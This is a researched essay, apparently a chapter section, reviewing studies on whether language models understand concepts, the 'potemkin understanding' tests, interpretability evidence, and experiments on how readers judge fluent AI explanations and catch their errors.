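The essay *Understanding AI* (2024) argues the opposite, that language models already have an elementary form of grounding and understand language in a basic sense, partly because large bodies of text mirror the world. Text about whales, for instance, frequently mentions breathing and calves because whales breathe and have calves. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Harnad first raised the grounding problem for older programs that worked with symbols, but a similar problem arises for models trained only on text. Many current models also learn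 from images, another source of evidence about the world, but this isn't the trial and error that Harnad has in mind.

One of Harnad's colleagues suggested giving a chatbot video and a robot's ability to handle objects, so that it could connect the words it already uses with things. In his blog post *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad replies that the robot would first have to learn basic categories for itself, and that until then the chatbot's words would be as useless to it "as a bible to a baby".

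Harnad also gives one of the best reasons to doubt that an explainer needs concepts. Someone who has never seen a zebra, but knows horses and stripes, can recognise one after reading that it is shaped like a horse and has stripes. The explanation works even if its words mean nothing to the person or machine that produced it. "The right words are enough," he writes. ChatGPT can therefore ground a new word for its users, as a dictionary does, without having any grounding itself.

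This undermines the premise that an explainer must have concepts. But people trust a dictionary because the lexicographers who wrote it know what zebras are, whereas nobody checks each sentence a chatbot writes before the user reads it. The important question for the reader is therefore whether a model reliably finds the right words, including for things that few people have written about.

### Prediction and explanation

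Chomsky and colleagues argue that, besides lacking grounding, machine learning models describe and predict without positing causal mechanisms. In their example, someone lets go of an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity.

A chatbot can easily write that the apple would not have fallen without gravity, since many books say similar things. Chomsky and colleagues would presumably reply that it is only repeating them, but their essay contains no experiment that could settle whether it is. The conversation they reproduce is about the ethics of making Mars habitable, and they did not test their guess that a program might misread their example sentence. Beckmann and Queloz's objection applies here too, because a system trained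 to predict may learn a mechanism if the mechanism improves its predictions.

Some philosophers have also defended explanations that mention no mechanism. In *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), Wesley Salmon proposed that explaining an outcome means citing the factors that change its probability. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a group A if:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

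Suppose 60% of all patients with a streptococcal infection recover within a week, but 80% of those who take penicillin do. Penicillin is then relevant to a quick recovery and helps explain it. If 40% of patients with resistant bacteria recover within a week whether or not they take the drug, penicillin does not help explain their recovery.

Even on an account like this, which seems to suit a statistical model, the explainer has to separate resistant infections from ordinary ones, so it needs good categories though it may not need causes. Another difficulty is that a language model learns the statistics of text rather than of patients. If people write more about cures than about failures, the word "recovered" will follow "penicillin" more often than patients given penicillin recover. Salmon later came to think that causes explain an event and that statistical relevance is evidence of those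 causes.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for models that explain people's choices. One program could correctly predict that a shopper will choose the cheaper coffee, and another could then write a plausible reason, even if price had nothing to do with the choice. Wang argues that a model deserves credit for explaining a decision only if the evidence can distinguish its account from such a rationalisation. To test a claim about how people respond to losses, for example, researchers could change what counts as a loss and see whether people's choices change as the claim predicts.

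Wang's argument concerns human decisions, whose real reasons are often unknown. Most people who ask a chatbot why whales surface want an explanation that biologists have tested, and they can check the answer against a textbook without knowing how the model produced it. Wang's stricter standard matters more when a model offers an explanation that nobody has tested.

Researchers can also test a model on cases where resemblance is misleading. A whale shark, for example, has "whale" in its name and is as long as many whales, but it has gills and does not nurse its young. A model that can define "mammal" but classifies the whale shark as one has not understood the definition.

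## Defining a concept and using it correctly

People who can define a concept well can usually apply it, so a good definition is normally a sign of understanding. A teacher would be puzzled by a student who defined "mammal" correctly and then called the whale shark a mammal. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains why people depend on signs like this. We want a doctor or a pilot to have robust competence, meaning the ability to succeed in unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones. But we usually see little of anyone's past performance, and most of what we see is routine. Listening to an explanation takes only a few minutes, and someone who explains a subject well will probably cope with an unusual case too.

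A correct definition is a less dependable sign of understanding in a language model than in a person, because definitions are among the easiest things to learn from text. Many pages define a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables. A model can reproduce that definition and still miscount the syllables in a new poem, much as DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in its own name.

### Keystones and potemkins

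Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, built a formal framework around this problem. They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant text, such as a possible definition or example, into valid and invalid uses:

f: X → {0, 1}

X is the set of relevant texts, and 1 means valid. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. Nobody can check a person's judgement of every text in X, so examiners rely on a *keystone*, a minimal set of questions that only someone with the correct interpretation would get entirely right. Formally, S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a human might have:

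f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S ⟹ f = f\*

Keystones work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define haikus wrongly, and will also write and judge them wrongly. The table compares this person with two others.

| Respondent | Defines "haiku" | Judges a 5-7-5 poem | Judges a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
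| Person who understands | Right | Right | Right |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model with potemkin understanding | Right | Right | Wrong |

If these two people were the only people, the definition alone would be a keystone. The model passes this keystone without having the correct interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. A *potemkin* is a question that the model gets wrong despite passing the keystone. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no human does, a good mark on a human exam doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

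In the researchers' best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of the third line. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

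### What the test found

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Whereas Shani and colleagues had measured embeddings, this test examined answers. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct, or about 211 out of 224. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined, with three kinds of task:

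- *Classifying:* The model says whether something is an example of the concept. The examples included lines from recent poetry competitions, games devised by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts in which psychologists had looked for biases.
- *Generating:* The model writes an example under certain conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity".
- *Editing:* The model changes an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it.

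The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying figure looks worse than it is. A yes-or-no question can be guessed half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make chance performance count as 1. The ordinary accuracy is therefore:

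1 − 0.55 ÷ 2 = 0.725

The models classified about 72% of the examples correctly. The rates for the other two tasks are not doubled, so the models got those tasks right about 60% of the time. The table gives ordinary error rates, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
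| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Whether models find it harder to recognise a concept or to construct an example of it depends on the subject. They were good at recognising concepts from game theory and bad at constructing examples, while the reverse was true for psychological biases.

Some of these failures may have little to do with whether the model understood the concept. One game-theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (where no player can do better without another doing worse), sometimes without repeating any number. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still lose track of 18 payoffs. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only 22% of the game-theory generation tasks, so the tasks were not impossible for models of that time.

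The psychological tasks have a different problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when writing or editing examples of biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists on 31% of the Reddit posts. The correct answer for each post was taken to be the majority view of three psychologists, and one may often have disagreed with the other two.

### The missing comparison with people

The researchers did not give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. They support their assumption about humans with selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. In one, GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, which could be anything between 5 and 9.

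The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions to pass exams and can't apply them. Its author still doubts that people would be wrong 20% to 30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The post puts the error rates for generating and editing at only about 20% because it halves figures that the researchers had never doubled.

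Some evidence also counts against the idea that models misunderstand things in a peculiarly non-human way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to everyday reasoning problems and found that they often made similar mistakes on the same items. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and wording, a small model, Gemma 4 12B, matched individual people's answers as well as people matched each other's. These problems didn't involve defining a concept and then applying it, so the study weakens that idea without refuting the potemkin results.

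A single correct definition is also a rather lenient test of understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter ones, leaving out models that did no better than chance. After a correct definition alone, a model got ten further classifications all right 19% of the time, rising to 40% if it had also classified four examples correctly. If every answer had an independent 72.5% chance of being right, ten in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain concepts. Checking a few examples is therefore informative, but far from a guarantee that the model will classify others correctly.

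### Reasoning models and newer tests

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering. It was slightly better at classifying than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, but much worse at editing, with an error rate of 52% compared with 36%.

A further experiment added the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one fit the concept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves about 30% of the time, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so at most 2% of the time. GPT-4o's failure to recognise its own examples therefore isn't typical of reasoning models.

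However, models that were consistent on one task were not consistent on a harder one. In the last experiment, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote new questions about the same concept, answered them and graded the answers. Across nine models, the grade contradicted the model's own answer about 31% of the time, and for o3-mini about 33%. For example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. Some disagreements may come from badly written questions, since the models wrote those too.

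There appears to be no published rerun of the potemkin test on the leading models of late 2026. Related studies suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed:

- *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether items are acceptable with how well they list the acceptable items themselves. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging on one type of problem, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower. Both still had a large gap on problems involving computer code. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so these results probably understate what the models can do.
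- *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to graduate economics problems without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, whether or not a model reasoned by default. The models still wrote complete explanations that were consistent with their wrong answers.

The 2025 percentages are therefore out of date, but a model's ability to explain a concept is still imperfect evidence that it can use the concept correctly.

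### Several mechanisms behind one answer

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) accept these failures but dispute that the understanding is an illusion. They argue that GPT-4o had some understanding of rhyme, since it could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the bad rhyme, but that this knowledge did not determine the word it wrote.

This can happen because many mechanisms work in parallel inside a language model. Each uses the numbers that earlier layers produced and adds its own contribution, and the next token depends on all the contributions together. Queloz and Beckmann compare the model to a jury that has new members every day, who work from their predecessors' notes. Some jurors are experts, while others merely count how often a name comes up, and the jury delivers a single verdict even though no one is in charge.

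For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Together, these results give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. This explanation correctly describes how to add, but not what the model did, so its quality is weak evidence of the quality of the calculation.

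A model can also contain a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer. The argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is absurd but logically valid. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly judges the form of such arguments, but other mechanisms respond to how believable the content is and can outweigh it. In a separate bracket-matching task, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

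In other cases, the model has the right mechanism, but it stays inactive, lacks enough computation, or receives a garbled version of the problem. A model trained on Manhattan taxi journeys sometimes chose turns that would require impossible streets, and the researchers who tested it concluded that it had not learned the city's map. A later analysis found an accurate map inside the model and traced the errors to the part that located the taxi on that map.

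Something similar may have happened with the poem. "Soft" sounds rather like "frost" and "lost", so a mechanism that responds to nearby sounds might have outweighed the one that applies the rhyme scheme. Nobody seems to have tested this, and we can't tell from GPT-4o's answers alone whether it's true.

Success is equally hard to interpret. One small model classified film reviews as positive or negative quite reliably, but it based its answers partly on which actors the reviews mentioned. Replacing an actor's name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review often reversed the model's classification.

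Queloz and Beckmann are right that failure at one task doesn't prove a lack of understanding. A model that calls the whale shark a mammal might have the right standard and fail to apply it. But their view would be impossible to refute if anyone could explain away every mistake by supposing that other mechanisms had overridden a good one. Testing it requires experiments like the one on brackets, which find the mechanism and show that strengthening it corrects the answer.

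The distinction is also little help to someone who needs the right word for a poem. Queloz and Beckmann recognise this by defining a model as understanding what it is doing in a particular case only if sound mechanisms, correctly applied, control the answer. By that standard, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft".

### Whether trust needs a notion of understanding

It might seem simpler to drop the word "understanding" and ask only whether a model is reliable, as Karnatak and colleagues do when they judge systems by how their outputs function for users. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the notion comes back anyway. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis:

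1. The doctor could say that the model only matches patterns. But that is equally true of good and bad diagnoses, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.
2. The doctor could look at the model's record. But a score of 95% on a medical test may rest on shortcuts, and this case is unusual.
3. The doctor could look only at similar cases. But which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what the doctor wants to find out.
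4. The doctor therefore has to ask whether the model's answer follows the connections between causes, symptoms and treatments, or only superficial associations. This is the difference between understanding and parroting, whatever the doctor calls it.

Researchers can sometimes answer that last question. In one experiment, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, headache and severe abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and had it suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The description had activated the model's features for pre-eclampsia, and these had activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. The diagnosis was evidently part of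 how the model reached its original answer.

The argument is less convincing for routine questions. People trust a thermometer without asking whether it understands fever, because its makers have established the range in which it works. Similarly, a long record of correct answers to common questions about diabetes could justify trusting a model with another such question. Understanding matters most when a case is new, because someone then has to judge whether the model's past success will carry over to it.

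Even there, the argument shows only that we need the distinction, not that any particular model falls on the right side of it. The detailed evidence comes mainly from small or older models, and Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that the largest ones are too complex to reverse-engineer completely. A doctor can't inspect a model's features at all, but can test its behaviour instead, for example by changing an irrelevant detail to see whether the diagnosis stays the same, and a relevant one to see whether the diagnosis changes.

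### Mathematical proof as evidence

Mathematics offers an unusually strict test of whether a model can use a concept. Its definitions are exact, and a proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from them, no matter how fluently the proof is written.

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It has to use the definition of an even number as twice a whole number. The two numbers are then 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. Listing examples such as 4 + 6 = 10 would not prove this for every pair of even numbers.

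This resembles the generating task in the potemkin test, because the model had to produce an example that meets precise conditions. But this problem had been open for decades, so there was no known example to copy. In the four-part argument, the sceptic's premise is that learning from text produces only groupings by resemblance. The proof is strong evidence against that premise, because an operator that merely resembled the right kind would not have met the conditions.

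A single checked proof doesn't show how often a model uses concepts correctly, because the proof checker may have rejected a thousand earlier attempts. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually gets only one answer, unchecked, and few everyday concepts have definitions that a program can check.

Without a checker, models sometimes write arguments that only look like proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found circular reasoning, in which a step depends on its own conclusion, in 64 of 154 proofs by Mistral's Magistral, but in only one of 114 by GPT-5. Even fairly recent models had difficulty filling a gap in somebody else's proof or recognising that it couldn't be filled. Claude Opus 4.5 did this correctly only 41% of the time.

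Even a correct proof is weak evidence that a model can explain, because a program can confirm that a proof is correct whether or not anyone learns from it why the result is true.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann argue that people compress what they know into simple principles partly because they have to demonstrate it and teach it to others. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so it may reach what they call opaque understanding, meaning understanding that yields good predictions but is too complicated for people to follow.

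### What a correct definition is worth

Readers can't assume that a definition is correct just because another model approves it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models detect errors deliberately added to technical definitions, and every model accepted 69 of the altered definitions. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one of the other models rejected. One of these described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. Sometimes a reasoning model identified a possible problem and accepted the definition anyway. For an important term, a textbook or technical standard is a better check.

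A correct definition is useful even if the model can't apply it, because the reader can. Someone who has just learned what an ABAB rhyme scheme is can see that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out". When a definition takes practice to apply, as with Pareto optimality, the reader can test the model on a few cases with known answers, preferably ones where appearances mislead. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a dolphin is a mammal could first ask about the whale shark, which is a fish.

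## Whether readers can tell a sound explanation from a fluent one

Testing a model on cases with known answers takes some knowledge of the subject, and people usually ask for explanations because they lack it. The false sentence "Dulaglutide lowered the young people's blood sugar and their BMI" reads as smoothly as the true one, which says the drug had no effect on BMI. A reader who hasn't seen the trial has to judge the explanation by other things, such as how long, clear or confident it is.

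### Explanations of right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers or merely persuade them. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

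A control group of 25 saw only the answers. Three other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of it, or an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards. The last group saw arguments both for and against. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers that each group accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
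|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In the paper's results, reasoning traces made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones, while one-sided arguments made them accept more of both. The abstract describes both kinds of explanation as persuasive but not informative, which is less favorable to the traces than the results are. People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted the smallest share of wrong ones, though still nearly half. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

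Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Whether participants felt they understood was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 US adults. It used hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, with or without an explanation, and then gave their own answer.

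Adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with the wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question (28%, down from 65%), which might have exposed the mistake.

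In both experiments, explanations helped readers somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, since acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. But a reader given a wrong answer is still quite likely to believe it, and a good argument for it can make belief more likely.

### Length and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied which features of an explanation people respond to. A total of 301 people read models' answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. To measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated:

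AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate ÷ all pairs

Suppose a reader estimates the chance that each of four answers is correct, giving the two right answers 90% and 60% and the two wrong answers 80% and 50%. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect reader scores 1.

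Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations included little of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded, regardless of whether the answer was right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in the long ones but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". They were also much more confident in explanations that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not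 sure".

People respond to length in human writing too. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, that linked an explanation's length to how useful people found it. It also cites a study in which a model's answers to such questions often contained errors, yet readers sometimes preferred them because they were well written. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots explain so much by default because developers train them partly on people's ratings.

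### Learners and patients

Judging answers one by one is an artificial task, so researchers have also tested people using a chatbot to get something done. Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). The 177 learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems.

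Learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which seldom helps a beginner. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

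In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners feedback on 12 mathematics problems. The feedback was always wrong, wrong half the time or always right, and a fourth group got none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was always right both improved more than those who got none. The researchers think the learners with wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder, because they spent more time on the problems and were more confused. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time, which was closest to using a real chatbot, made no significant gain. The final test repeated the questions from the first one, so it may have measured memory of particular problems.

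The kind of error may explain much of the difference between the two studies. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams and distinguished obvious errors from convincing ones. In one case, the model mentioned birds and fish in its feedback on a question about owning dogs and cats. A student who has just read the question will probably notice this. A well-worded but wrong explanation of a statistical concept is much harder to spot, and the student may go on believing it.

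Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name possible causes and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

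The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full descriptions directly. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, significantly less often than the control group, and were no better than that group at deciding what to do.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the participant's first message left out important details, before there was any answer to judge. Participants also had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

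The wording of a question could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer, so neither had reason to suspect that the advice was so unstable.

People with relevant training may do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that, in a trial with 68 medical students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without. The two trials used different cases and tasks, so training may not explain all of the difference between their results. But medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a diagnosis that doesn't fit.

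Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and today's models are much more capable. OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a clinician, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. A better model will probably make fewer mistakes and may ask better questions, but only trials with real people can show whether its users will get better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

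### When a model explains its own answer

A reader who doubts an answer may ask the model how it reached it. The model then runs again and predicts more text. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that this text does not report how the model produced the answer. A true report would have to draw on the weights or internal numbers behind the answer. If the model can't consult these, its explanation is just the same kind of text as the answer. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

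Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the method taught in school, which the model had not used. A reader may mistake such an account for evidence that the model worked carefully.

Sarkar's example is a group of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had checked whether a case was real by asking ChatGPT itself, which replied that the case was real and available in legal databases.

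Readers can't easily recognise a genuine account of a model's reasoning. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a different model wrote an argument for the AI's answer afterwards. Participants rated this argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, but rated the actual reasoning trace as helpful only 57% of the time. Even a trace may leave out what determined the answer.

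Sarkar's conclusion that models cannot explain themselves depends on the premise that they have no access to their own processing. The argument doesn't settle whether trained networks have some such access, which is an empirical question. Models can at least provide useful information about whether an answer is right. In one test, Steyvers and colleagues asked a model whether its own answers to trivia questions were true. The probability it gave to "true" separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.78. The model could assess somebody else's answers in the same way, so this isn't insight into how it found its own, but it is more useful to a reader than an invented account of the process.

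### What helps readers notice errors

Stating uncertainty helps readers if the stated uncertainty varies with the actual risk of error. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by analysing only the judgements in which an explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers then estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve.

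A warning on every answer is less useful. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. They could not tell from the wording which answers to doubt. Words for probability are also easy to misread. According to the headline of USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people take it to mean 65%.

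Sources help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to an answer without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. When the answer also had an explanation, the links reduced agreement with wrong answers less, from 83% to 77%.

Most participants, 189 out of 308, never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The researchers had also found that the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, which readers of an ordinary chatbot can't take for granted.

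Contradictions are another useful sign that an explanation is wrong. One of Theta's wrong explanations claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

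Shorter answers may make faulty reasoning easier to see. Li, Song and colleagues found that learners detected more logical errors when the chatbot was less wordy, although they did not consult other resources more often.

The layout of an explanation can also affect how well readers spot errors, but people don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, some with a single planted error. The most popular format presented a plan and then carried it out. With this format, readers found the faulty step in 57% of the flawed solutions and reported errors in 19% of the sound ones. With plain step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 95% and 8%. Each person judged only one solution in each format, so these percentages are rough.

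There is reason for caution about designs that researchers have tested mainly by asking users for their opinion. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split a model's reasoning into self-contained steps and let users highlight how the steps depended on each other. Users found this more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text, but their ratings don't establish that they would catch more errors.

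Seeing the case against an answer may help most when the reader is unsure. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time, 64% of judgements were correct when they saw arguments for and against the answer, compared with 47% when they saw the answer alone. Those who said they knew the solution immediately did worse with the arguments, at 62% compared with 80%. The differences may be partly chance, because few judgements came from the second group, but an argument against a right answer could plausibly confuse someone who already knew it.

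A chatbot can also make readers do more of the thinking. Sarkar cites an experiment in which people judged logical arguments better when an AI framed its explanations as questions, and evidence that readers understand a text better when it prompts them to ask what they have understood so far. But making people more careful is not always enough. Palod and colleagues describe a study in which several interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice without improving people's overall ability to rely on a model at the right times.

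### Textbooks and human experts

Textbooks and experts make mistakes too, and lay readers often can't catch those either. In Bean and colleagues' trial, participants chose the right course of action only 43% of the time overall, and those with ordinary sources did no better than those with chatbots. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024) compared how 92 students learned from books, the web and ChatGPT. Their understanding of the main concepts did not differ between the tools, but books were better than ChatGPT for long-term retention.

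Other people can catch a textbook's errors more easily than a chatbot's. An editor, a teacher and thousands of students may read the same sentence, and once one of them finds a mistake, the publisher can correct it for everyone. A chatbot writes a new explanation for each conversation, and the person who asked may be the only one who reads it. On the other hand, a printed mistake can mislead every reader until the next edition, and a reader can't ask a book to clarify a confusing sentence.

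Fluency is usually better evidence of knowledge in a doctor or teacher than in a chatbot, though they too can be fluent and wrong. Few people can talk easily about a rare disease without having studied it, and many will hesitate or refer the question to a specialist when they reach the limits of what they know. A chatbot can write about the same disease as smoothly as about the colour of the sky. Readers who have learned from other people to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge will therefore be misled most on the subjects where the chatbot is least reliable.
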